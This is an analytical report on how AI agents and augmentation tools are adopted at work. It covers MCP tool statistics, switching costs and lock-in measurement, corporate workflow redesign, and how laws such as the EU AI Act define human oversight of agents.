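Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) measured the supply of agent tools in May 2026, counting 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers from seven public directories. That is almost four times Stein's total from three months earlier, but Cohere searched more places, so the number of tools may not have grown that much.

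Cohere, an AI developer, matched each tool to the closest entry in a US government database of work tasks and asked a language model whether the tool could carry out that task. Tools that merely inform a person, or handle one step of a process the person coordinates, did not count. Only 2.6% of the tools qualified. Cohere calls this a minimum because companies keep many of their own connectors private.

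The other 97.4% are not all augmentation tools. Many perform part of a familiar job, and a person or an agent could combine them. A substantial share exist only to let agents operate, for example by finding other agents or managing their sessions. Cohere also found that experts' views of what is technically feasible predicted which tools developers had built, but workers' preferences about what to automate did not. This fits Acemoglu and colleagues' claim that demand from workers has little influence on the direction of AI, although the comparison covered only 65 occupations.

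Neither collection records what agents do with the tools. Two companies have published figures on this, and they differ widely. Composio's *Agents @ Work* (2026), based on agents that reach other companies' apps through Composio's service, reports that 93% of requests in one week of November only read data. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, says that nearly a third of the calls to its MCP server create or change something.

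| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stein | Public MCP tools | 36% can act |
| Stein | The same kind of tools, weighted by downloads | 65% can act |
| Cohere | Public MCP tools | 2.6% can complete a recorded work task |
| Composio | Requests from agents to apps | 7% write |
| Atlassian | Tool calls to its own server | Nearly a third write |

These results can all be right, because the first three measure what tools can do and the last two measure what agents did. For example, an email server might have four tools that read messages and six that send, label or delete them. Stein's method would count each download of that server as 60% action. If an agent then used it to make 93 requests to read and seven to send, Composio's method would count 7% action.

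The mix of work explains some of the difference between the two logs. Composio's agents made 108 reads for every write in calendars and 44 in email, but only six in code and 1.8 in customer support. More than 40% of their activity was in communication apps, which lowers the overall share of writes. In customer support, about 36% of requests were writes, close to what Atlassian reports.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. Composio has a separate category for task-management apps, probably the nearest match to Jira, and its agents made 22 reads per write there. Part of the remaining gap may come from the unit of measurement. Suppose an agent searches a long list of tickets, opens one and updates it. It has made two read calls and one write call, so a third of its tool calls are writes. But if the search fetches 20 pages of results and each page counts as a request, the same job takes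 21 reads and one write, so less than 5% of the requests are writes.

Commercial interest probably affects which figures the companies publish. In a post announcing new features for multi-step work, Atlassian describes agents as "teammates with commit access" and says that every write makes its products more useful to the next agent. Composio gains from heavy use of its service but has no obvious reason to prefer reads to writes. Stein has nothing to sell, though the study is about risk and treats a growing ability to act as a warning sign.

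Atlassian's usage totals seem less dramatic than its language. It reports over five million calls per working day and over a million users per month, or about five calls per monthly user per working day, fewer than two of them writes. That could be a product manager asking a chatbot to look up three tickets and update one. The average may hide a few agents that run all day, but a write isn't evidence that an agent acted without human direction.

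The ratio of an agent's reads to its writes depends on the job and is nearly useless for telling whether a person is in charge. According to Gergely, 90% of the text that Cursor's models process is input, mostly existing code and documentation. He compares this with an old rule of thumb that programmers read code ten times as much as they write it. An agent that wrote a legal brief on its own would also read dozens of precedents and save one document.

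### Would the same connectors serve a tool?

Stein, like Feng and colleagues, treats an agent's autonomy as depending on how someone configures it, regardless of what it is connected to. The standard itself also seems fairly neutral. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes its three parts: functions that a model can call, read-only data such as files and logs, and reusable templates for instructions. An augmentation tool for lawyers could use all three. It would need the same connection to a case-law database as an agent, and the same function for filing documents when the lawyer clicked "file this".

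The tilt towards agents comes from what people build with the standard. In Stein's data, tools for open-ended settings, such as the whole web or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved tools that can act. A person at her computer has less need for software that moves the mouse for her. But even if augmentation tools could use none of these open-ended tools, they could still reuse the connectors that make up about half of downloads. The real share is probably higher, because Stein's open-ended group includes general access to files, which augmentation tools would also need.

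Any missing connectors would also be cheap to make. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. A small funder could pay for connectors that an augmentation tool might need but that nobody has had much reason to write, such as one that stores a lawyer's reasons for rejecting a precedent.

### What it would cost to go back

If connectors can mostly be put to other uses, the difficulty of leaving agents must come mainly from something else, possibly subscriptions. By November 2026, according to Cursor's *Pricing*, customers were buying Cursor in a bundle with the chatbot Grok and extra features on the social network X. The price list mentions agents but not completion, although Cursor's website still has a page for Tab, its completion feature. The $30 plan includes cloud agents and code hosting. A customer can cancel it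 at any time, but a team that keeps its code with the same company would also have to move that code.

Working documents may tie teams to agents as well. Schieferdecker argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) that AI-based software production creates new path dependencies. Specifications and company guidelines, which used to describe a system for people, are becoming instructions that agents carry out. These documents would keep much of their value if a team changed how it works with AI, because a new colleague can read the same instructions.

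Code that nobody has read is harder to deal with. Gergely reports that the median Cursor user generates about 700 lines a week with it, and a user at the 90th percentile about 9,000. The table shows the time and cost of reading a year's output, assuming 50 working weeks, a reading speed of 200 lines an hour and a cost of $100 an hour.

| | Median user | User at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
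| Lines in a year | 35,000 | 450,000 |
| Hours to read them | 175 | 2,250 |
| Cost | $17,500 | $225,000 |

These are upper limits, because programmers read some of the code as they go and later delete some of it. Even so, the heavy user would need more than a working year to catch up. A foundation with $50 million could pay for fewer than 3,000 median users to catch up, about a fifth of the number JetBrains surveyed. It might do better to fund a tool that helps programmers understand unfamiliar code, which would reduce the time everyone needs to catch up and would be an augmentation tool.

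Switching costs in software were therefore low in 2025 and are probably rising, fastest for the people who delegate most. A funder could measure them by asking developers how much they would want to be paid to work for a week with code completion only. Each developer would name one price for a new project and another for a project that agents had helped to build. The organisers would then pick one of the two projects and an offer at random. Developers whose price for that project was no higher than the offer would do the week and receive the offer, and the rest would carry on as before. Exaggerating a price would not raise the offer and could only lose the developer a deal they would have liked.

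Suppose the average developer asked for $1,000 to work without agents on a new project and $3,000 to do so on an old one. The $1,000 would mostly reflect how much better she finds working with agents. The extra $2,000 would be the cost of returning to code she no longer knows. If that cost doubled in a year, the dominant way of working with AI would be getting harder to change, even if adoption had stayed flat.

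| Test | Agent users per completion user | Action share of MCP downloads | Extra payment wanted on old projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to agents? | Partly, since some users direct every step | Partly, since augmentation tools can act on request | Yes |
| Cost of reversal? | Unknown | Low for most connectors | The trial measures it |
| Leads or lags? | Lags | Leads, since public connectors can appear months before built-in ones | Leads, if the code piles up before people want to leave |
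| Separates open from closed? | Poorly | Hardly at all | Fairly well |
| Does the source gain? | Yes, Cursor sells agents | Not commercially | Little, if the organiser is neutral |

Paying 200 developers an average of $2,500 each would cost $500,000, and their employers might also want compensation for slower work. One weakness of the design is that a programmer who is out of practice would ask for more on both projects, so her price for a new project would reflect both the quality of agents and her own loss of skill. To separate the two, the organisers could pay some participants to practise for a month before asking them to name a price.

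## Agents in company workflows

A programmer who stops using agents may have to take over code she doesn't understand. A company can have the same problem with a whole process, such as approving loans or drafting contracts. The difficulty depends on how deeply the company has built agents into the process, which the best-known adoption figures don't measure.

### Three depths of integration

A law firm can adopt agents at three levels. At the first, it buys every lawyer a subscription, and some use it. At the second, it adds an agent to its existing process. The agent writes the first draft of each brief, but the file still passes from a junior lawyer to a senior one to a partner. At the third, the firm rebuilds the process so that it no longer works without agents. Clients enter their facts in a format that software can read, several agents research and draft at once, and a partner sees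 only the briefs that an automatic check flags. The firm has stopped hiring the junior lawyers who used to do the research.

*From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar progression in three stages. In Augmentation, AI speeds up separate tasks while people decide the order of the work and answer for the result. In Automation, people delegate routine tasks to AI, but the forms, queues, approvals and meetings remain. In Reconstruction, the company redesigns the workflow around things AI does well, such as working in parallel and monitoring continuously. It removes or reorders steps and turns some of them into rules that software enforces. The researchers, who all work at Microsoft, think Augmentation dominates today and that coding is among the first fields to show elements of Reconstruction.

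They compare this with the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor made only modest gains, and productivity surged once they redesigned the factory layout. The comparison also helps to explain switching costs. After rearranging a factory around electric motors, an owner who wanted to go back would have had to rearrange it again instead of just changing the engine.

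Here is what leaving agents might cost a firm with 50 lawyers, using invented numbers:

| Depth | What leaving requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Cancelling the subscriptions | Almost nothing |
| Agent added to the old process | 20 hours of practice for each of 20 junior lawyers, at $100 an hour | $40,000 |
| Rebuilt process | Recruiting and training 15 junior lawyers at $80,000 each, and $300,000 for new procedures | $1.5 million |

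The first two costs are small because the old process is still there. The people who used to write first drafts still work at the firm, and their colleagues still expect drafts from them. After a rebuild, the firm has to recreate the old process or design another one.

Companies can also redesign workflows around AI tools that aren't agents. MIT Sloan describes a tool at Schneider Electric that suggests next steps to technicians troubleshooting machinery and has halved the average time engineers spend on maintenance reports. If Schneider reorganised its field service around this tool, giving it up would be expensive, but technicians would still direct the repairs. A count of redesigned workflows therefore measures commitment to AI in general, not just to agents.

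Rothschild and colleagues worry about a different kind of lock-in, in which companies stop at the second stage and keep improving workflows designed for people, making a later rebuild more expensive. They name four obstacles to rebuilding: nobody has settled who is accountable when an agent fails, much company data is hard for machines to use reliably, most business software assumes a human user, and managers find small improvements safer than large ones. They want companies to overcome these obstacles. For a funder who prefers augmentation tools, the same obstacles leave more time to act, because a company that still has its approvals and its staff can go back cheaply.

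The time left to change course may run out suddenly. Rothschild and colleagues expect a new company without old systems, or a group of companies acting together, to show that a rebuilt workflow is better, and competitors will then have to follow. If they are right, leaving agents could stay easy for years and then quickly become hard across an industry.

### What adoption surveys count

The most quoted figure on agents in companies comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

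The online survey in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, 595 of them from the larger companies. It asked respondents how far their organisation was using agents in each of several business functions. It defined agents as systems based on foundation models that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. The percentages are shares of respondents, so two employees of the same company could both be counted.

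A company counts towards the 40% if it is scaling agents in even one function. Across the whole sample, the share of respondents whose organisations are scaling agents is highest in IT, at 12%, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%. In manufacturing it is 3%. Organisations that are scaling agents appear to do so in about three functions on average, based on adding up the shares for the 11 functions and dividing by the share of respondents whose organisations are scaling agents anywhere.

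The US Census Bureau's figure is lower, at 22% of firms, even though it covers any use of AI in any business function. A firm where one employee summarises documents with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed its customer service to agents. Neither survey asks who directs the work, whether the company could still do the work the old way, or what stopping would cost.

McKinsey classes survey respondents as "high performers" if they attribute at least 5% of their organisation's operating earnings to AI and call its impact significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, up from 55% a year earlier. Among other respondents whose organisations use AI, a quarter said they had redesigned workflows. There were only 92 high performers and 1,429 others, so the combined share is about 28%. This is probably a better upper limit on the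 third depth than the 40%, though respondents may have interpreted "fundamentally" differently, and some of these companies may have redesigned their work around augmentation tools.

The survey also found that 37% of respondents said AI had some effect on earnings, about the same as the year before. Companies that were expanding their use of agents without earning more might drop them, so agents could be popular but easy to displace. Another explanation, from Rothschild and colleagues, is that companies pay for new data systems and procedures long before the gains appear. The unchanged share fits both explanations, so it doesn't help a funder much.

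Suppliers report much higher returns. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 80% of more than 500 technical leaders said their investments in agents were already delivering measurable economic returns. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a project can pay for itself without visibly changing a large company's earnings. But the technical leaders were in effect evaluating their own projects, and Anthropic sells the models that run many agents.

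### Who directs the work

Usage records can show what people do with AI, which a manager answering a survey may not know. The largest public collection is Anthropic's Economic Index, which analyses conversations with the company's model, Claude. A classifier puts each conversation into one of five patterns, which Anthropic groups into automation and augmentation.

| Pattern | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|
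| Directive | "Translate this contract" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | "Edit this letter", then "make it less formal" | Automation |
| Task iteration | A lawyer and Claude rework an argument together | Augmentation |
| Validation | A lawyer asks Claude to check her draft | Augmentation |
| Learning | A lawyer asks how a rule of evidence works | Augmentation |

These groups do not correspond to augmentation tools and autonomous agents. A one-step contract translation counts as automation but may not involve an agent. A lawyer who corrects a letter five times is also in the automation group, although she directed each change. The *automation share* is therefore best read as a measure of how little people contribute to a conversation.

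In September 2025, Anthropic reported automation in 77% of business uses of its API, which companies use to connect Claude to their own software. The share was about 50% on Claude.ai, the chat product. Augmentation on Claude.ai then rose slightly, from 52% of conversations in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that automation in the API data "decreased sharply" over the same three months.

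Augmentation can rise in both products while people delegate more overall, so the two increases don't establish that people are directing more of the work. Suppose each product has 100 conversations, with augmentation in 52 on Claude.ai and 25 on the API, for a combined share of 38.5%. If the API then grows to 300 conversations with 30% augmentation, while Claude.ai stays at 100 with 53%, the combined share falls to about 36%. In reality, coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where delegation is more common.

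The way Anthropic counts API use may also have affected the result. Claude Code, its coding agent, splits a job into many small API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. PPC Land attributes the fall in automation to a change in how workflows are classified in the data.

In the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) gave no overall split in the main text but rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Conversations in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than those in the chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of this gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks in Claude Code. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single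 human prompt.

Better models don't fully explain the gap. Among conversations that used Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision, and suggests that a funder could change how people work without paying for a new model. But people also choose products to suit their habits. Someone who wants to delegate writing a blog post may open Claude Code for that reason, so the gap overstates the effect of design.

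Experienced users of Claude.ai seem to delegate less. In the March data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate with Claude and much less likely to give it a task outright. If using AI made people steadily more dependent on it, experienced users would probably delegate more. But the comparison leaves out people who had stopped using Claude, and experienced users who like to delegate may do so in Claude Code instead.

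In the June data, users also took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations about the work of higher-paid occupations as in those about lower-paid work, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn. At least in chat and Cowork, people were staying involved in higher-paid work.

All of these figures come from one developer, Anthropic, which chooses the categories, runs the classifier and sells the product. The fall in API automation doesn't obviously help Anthropic's sales, which makes it somewhat more credible. A funder would still want an outside researcher to classify a sample of the same conversations, and other developers to provide similar records. It would also need to know what happens after a conversation ends, because the records don't show whether a lawyer used a finished brief without reading it or rewrote every paragraph.

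### What would be hard to undo

A company's staffing is a better indicator than its software of its ability to stop using agents. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 American businesses that use Claude, including law firms, dental practices and a trucking company. They chose a varied sample, not a representative one.

Only two of the 58 had eliminated a job because of automation and laid off the person who did it, according to *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit. Another five had dismissed people who refused to use AI, and ten had hired people because of it. But two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, and nine had cut contractors. In the McKinsey survey, too, only 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce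 over the past year, although 32% of the previous year's respondents had expected it to.

The contractors would probably be the easiest to replace. Qubit reports that one financial company let go well over a hundred foreign data processors and developers. Companies had outsourced such work because they could describe it precisely. A company that still has those descriptions can give the work to another contractor, as long as the outsourcing firms survive.

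Reversing the use of AI is harder when companies never hired people for the work, because there are no former employees to rehire. Six start-ups built around AI told the interviewers that they would need, on average, four times as many employees without it. By that estimate, a start-up with 20 employees would have to hire 60 more, which would cost $6 million a year at $100,000 each. Giving up only agents should cost less, because augmentation tools might still provide some of AI's benefit.

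Junior jobs matter most in the long run, because they are how companies produce experienced staff. Suppose a law firm normally recruits ten graduates a year, and a graduate needs four years to learn to run a complex case. If the firm recruits only three a year from 2026 to 2028, it will be short of 21 experienced lawyers by 2032. It could hire from rivals, but if every firm had cut back, the profession as a whole would still be short. An analyst can calculate this shortfall years before anyone notices it.

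### Inside a company rebuilt around agents

Anthropic is one of the best-documented examples of the third depth. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues write in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that the company has "thoroughly molded its workflows around AI". By August, agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour employees worked.

Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* notes that the share of juniors among Anthropic's new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%. Technical hiring was growing in absolute terms, so this may not be the same problem as the law firm's. If the number of technical hires had tripled, 9% would be as many juniors as 27% was before. Better evidence of a change is that juniors' share of staff in technical departments has fallen from 21% to 14% since early 2025, and that around a third of machine-learning managers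 said they were hiring less because of AI.

Going back to the old way of working could require the legal department to hire many more people. Financial Express reports that the number of contracts processed per legal employee rose by a factor of 3.1 between December 2025 and May 2026. At the old rate, a team of ten would need 21 more people to handle the same number of contracts. It might need fewer, since some of the increase may have come from simpler contracts, and lawyers with good augmentation tools might work faster than the old rate. But hiring even half of those people would take months.

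People at Anthropic also can't keep up with what the agents produce. Reading all of their agents' output would take half the working week even for employees in non-technical jobs, by Wilmers and colleagues' estimate. In response, employees have built tools to monitor agents. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

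People seem to remain necessary even in a rebuilt company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions occur because an agent is waiting for a person. Business Today makes the much stronger claim that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting. If that is right and the agents' hours include the waiting, six agent hours contain little more than one hour of work, and the six-to-one ratio is weaker evidence of dependence than it seems.

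Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. But it may be an exception, because it builds the agents, employs people who are unusually good at using them, and benefits from appearing to be ahead. Companies with less expertise might take much longer to reach the same point, or never try.

### Skills, software and contracts

Staff who remain may lose the skills they would need to take the work back, which is one reason quality falls in Hila's model of delegation. Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users offers some evidence against this. In the survey, 68% of respondents said they were learning more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as those who delegated least. But people are poor judges of skills they have stopped using, and Anthropic acknowledges that its data don't rule out skill erosion.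 The respondents also weren't a random sample of workers. Nearly a third had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of employees in the United States.

Researchers could test directly whether lawyers' skills are declining by having them write a brief without agents and having other lawyers grade it without knowing who wrote it. They would then repeat the test a year later and compare lawyers who delegate heavily with colleagues who still do their own drafting.

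Software built with agents could also make companies dependent on them. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the functions itself with coding agents. The interviews for *Working with AI* produced detailed descriptions of 100 internal tools built with AI. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, 80 of them automated manual tasks and 20 replaced software the company used to buy. A company can usually buy a commercial product again, but if an employee who can't program built the tool with an agent, the company may need an agent to repair it.

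Contracts with AI suppliers look like less of an obstacle to change. Qubit reports that much of the AI software that companies bought from outside was out of date within months because newer models had overtaken it. Makers of augmentation tools could compete for each renewal, though a company that has already rebuilt its process around an agent will probably look for another agent.

### When companies change course

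Companies that abandon agents would provide some of the best evidence on how hard it is to stop using them. *Working with AI* can't show how common such companies are, because its interviewers spoke only to current customers. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs* points out that this excluded businesses that tried Claude and gave it up.

Some automation projects failed, and Anthropic found that resistance from experts could lead to "abandoned or fragile automations". Companies need their experts to set up a reliable automated process, but the experts may not want to build their own replacement. Under30CEO describes one company that tried to double the output of its expert reviewers with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering gift cards to persuade them. A failure at this point is probably easy to reverse, because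 the experts are still there and still know how to do the job.

One law firm changed how it used AI without giving it up. When AI began to write the first drafts of some documents, junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn by drafting. Headtopics' Japanese summary of the study says the firm responded by having junior and senior lawyers edit the AI's drafts together. This restores some of the lost training and moves the work back towards Feng and colleagues' middle levels. The change took some senior lawyers' time, but the firm didn't have to replace any software.

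These examples suggest that some companies can still partly reverse course easily, but they don't show how often companies do so. An announcement that a company has hired people back is also hard to interpret without knowing why. The agent may have done poor work, customers may have complained about dealing with a machine, or the company may have grown and needed more people anyway. To assess lock-in, researchers need to know how long the change took, what it cost and whether the company could find people who still knew the work. A funder could pay them to collect these details using suppliers' lists of lapsed customers, which would fill the gap in Anthropic's sample.

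### A week without agents

A more direct measure would be the time and money needed to run a process for a week without agents. The test should allow augmentation tools, because it is meant to measure the expense of giving up agents, and few companies would go back to working without any AI.

Like the price a programmer would ask for a week without agents, the raw cost would reflect both the quality of agents and the company's loss of people and knowledge. Only the loss is lock-in. To separate them, the organisers need to know what the process cost before agents arrived, adjusted for changes in wages and in the difficulty of the work:

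lost capability = cost per case without agents now − cost per case before agents.

Suppose a company's legal department reviews contracts at these invented costs:

| | Cost per contract |
|---|---|
| Before the company used agents | $400 |
| With agents | $150 |
| Test week without agents | $550 |

Agents save the company $250 per contract compared with its old process, which is a good reason to use them. The extra $150 in the test week measures the capability the company has lost. Another company might save just as much with agents and still manage at $400 without them. That company could switch to something better at any time, while the first would start at a disadvantage.

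Letting staff use augmentation tools that didn't exist before could hide some of the loss, because better tools would lower the test cost. The organisers could run a second, smaller group with only the old software. The difference between the two groups would also show how much today's tools are worth, which a funder would want to know.

Many companies have no good record of what a process used to cost, but they could repeat the test a year later with the same tools and measure the change. A rise from $550 to $700 would show that going back was becoming harder.

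A company could give one case in ten, chosen at random, to a separate team of people for a week, since handing them an entire live process would be risky, especially in a bank or a hospital. The organisers would count unfinished cases as well as costs, and have someone who doesn't know which team did the work check its quality. They should also compare the first day with the last. If the team is slow on Monday but close to normal by Friday, it was out of practice, but if it is still slow, the company may no longer have the necessary people or documents.

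One test would cost $40,000 in staff time if ten people each worked 40 hours at $100 an hour. Testing 50 companies twice would cost $4 million, plus the organisers' own costs and perhaps compensation to companies for the disruption. A foundation with $50 million could afford that, though it would be a large share of its budget to spend on measurement. It could start with ten companies that say they have rebuilt a process, since they are the most likely to have trouble.

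Banking is the most promising place to begin. Some American banks are already making backup plans to keep operations running if they have to shut down an agent, according to a source in Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that American and European regulators are examining banks' use of agents and their ability to recover from serious disruptions. Regulators could ask banks to record the cost of each exercise and publish the median without naming any bank.

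Some banks would be unable to take part in the test at short notice. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) covers a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. The study found most banks unprepared to stop a failing AI model or report the failure. A bank that can't switch off an agent safely can't run the test, and that inability would itself be a sign of dependence.

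Outside banking, a university or an independent auditor could organise the tests. Developers of agents shouldn't, because they would gain from showing that customers can't manage without agents. The companies most dependent on agents are the most likely to refuse, so the organisers should publish how many declined and why. Once a test becomes routine, a company may keep a few people practised in working without agents just to pass it. Choosing the process and the week at random would make that harder.

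| Test | Large companies scaling agents | Automation share of conversations | Junior share of new hires | Capability lost, from a week without agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to agents? | Yes, by the survey's definition | Partly, since simple requests count | No, since augmentation tools and the economy affect hiring too | Yes, if staff can use augmentation tools |
| Cost of reversal? | Unknown | Unknown | Can be estimated from recruitment and training costs | The test measures it |
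| Leads or lags? | Lags | Lags slightly | Leads, by several years | Leads, if companies test before they want to leave |
| Separates open from closed? | Poorly | Poorly | Somewhat | Fairly well |
| Does the source gain? | Somewhat, since McKinsey advises companies on AI | Yes, Anthropic sells Claude | Little, if the figures come from payrolls | Little, if the organiser is neutral |

Without such tests, hiring records are the best substitute, because companies already keep them and junior recruitment falls years before experienced staff become scarce. To see whether agents are responsible for a fall, an analyst could compare companies in the same industry that use mostly agents with those that use mostly augmentation tools. If both groups were cutting junior jobs at the same rate, agents wouldn't be the cause, and switching to tools wouldn't bring those jobs back.

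## How laws and standards define agents and human oversight

A company that wants to rely less on agents can change its own hiring and procedures but not the law, and laws outlast most software. If statutes, standards and contracts were written on the assumption that agents do the work, anyone who preferred augmentation tools would have to persuade legislators and judges as well as customers. If laws instead reserved certain decisions for people, those tools would keep a market even where agents were cheaper.

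### From a definition to a design

Suppose a court requires every brief to have a "responsible lawyer". If the court defines her as the person who signs, an agent can write the whole brief. If it defines her as the person who chose the arguments, the agent has to stop and let her choose, so the rule excludes agents that write the whole brief without stopping, even though it doesn't mention agents.

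Definitions also affect who pays for mistakes. Suppose a firm saves $100 a brief by using an agent instead of an augmentation tool, but one agent-written brief in 100 contains an error that costs $20,000, compared with one in 250 written with the tool. Errors then cost an average of $200 a brief with the agent and $80 with the tool. If the firm is liable, the tool is $20 a brief cheaper. If the developers of both products are liable and don't raise their prices to cover it, the agent is $100 a brief cheaper for the firm.

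Insurers and public buyers need definitions too. An insurer that covers lawyers' mistakes might pay only for errors in "AI output reviewed by a lawyer", which would make unreviewed work much riskier for the firm. A government department that invites bids for "an AI agent that closes 80% of cases without staff" excludes every augmentation tool. Suppliers then build agents to meet that demand, so the next department finds mostly agents on offer.

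### Rules written for agents

China has the most explicit target for adoption. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published guidelines for "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through the economy. The guidelines call for the "penetration rate" of smart terminals and intelligent agents to exceed 70% by 2027, according to a translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The target for 2030 is over 90%, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025).

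The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that nobody has explained how officials will measure this. The method could decide whether China meets its 70% target, because "terminals" are devices such as phones. Suppose 75% of people have a phone with AI features and 20% use an agent. China would already have passed 70% if either counted, but the rate would be at most 20% if a person needed both. A phone that suggests replies to its owner's messages is closer to an augmentation tool than to an agent, so China might reach its target with most people still directing the work.

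The guidelines direct officials and don't penalise companies, but they can still influence public spending and political support. Ministries have begun to build on them. An education plan from April 2026, translated by CSET as *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, promotes uses of AI from deciding where to build schools to speeding up research with agents. Each such plan adds to what the government would have to revise if it changed its approach.

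Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a governance framework specifically for "agentic AI" on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says the framework is meant to help organisations deploy agents responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: limiting risks in advance, making humans "meaningfully accountable", technical controls, and responsibility for end users. The framework therefore assumes that organisations will use agents, but it also calls for people to be accountable for them. Compliance is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

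NIST, the US government's standards institute, also assumes that people will use agents widely. Its AI centre announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to Werner's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems* (2026). NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says one aim is for agents to be "widely adopted with confidence". The programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, adds the aim of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" and says that industry will lead the work on standards.

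A standard like this has no penalties, but it can become hard to avoid, as MCP did, once enough products and customers depend on it. A bank might refuse to buy software that doesn't follow it. Its content could still suit both ways of working. For example, a standard for proving who a program is acting for would help an augmentation tool file a document for a lawyer as much as it would help an agent.

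The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every US state except New York, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can make a binding contract even if nobody has read the terms. A federal law passed in 2000 has similar provisions. Even so, in their official comment, the model law's drafters call the electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it and hold that person responsible for the results. They also expected that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and left courts free to apply the definition to such programs.

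The same Act gives sellers a reason to keep a person involved. A customer who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the transaction if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, so sellers can protect themselves by asking customers to confirm their orders.

This history should make a funder cautious about treating permissive laws as a sign of lock-in. The law had allowed programs to make contracts with each other for about 25 years before companies began to sell shopping agents, and consumers mostly kept placing their own orders. The law removed an obstacle, but people still needed agents that worked and a reason to use them.

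### A person who can press stop

The European Union's AI Act does not distinguish agents from tools. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes this wording as deliberately broad and technology-neutral. *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage in the European Commission's edition, says the wording means "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The minimum level of autonomy is therefore low. Software that chooses which precedents to show a lawyer probably meets it, as does an agent that writes her whole brief.

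The Commission confirms in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that "AI agent" has no legal definition but that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents. It calls its thinking preliminary. The law firm Steptoe warns in its guide *AI Agents* that liability rules usually assume clearly defined roles, which agents can blur. If an agent approves a bad loan, for example, the bank, the agent's supplier and the developer of the underlying model might all have contributed.

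A system's position on the scale does affect what the Act requires of it. Regulators can consider a model's autonomy when deciding whether to designate it as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Their designers must ensure that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a more autonomous system should generally need more oversight.

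But Article 14 does not require the overseer to direct the work. If a bank's AI system decides on loan applications, an employee who approves each decision could satisfy the article. So, perhaps, could one who watches a stream of decisions for anomalies and has a stop button. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the first is an approver and the second an observer, the two roles furthest from an augmentation tool. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though they too only check the system's answer.

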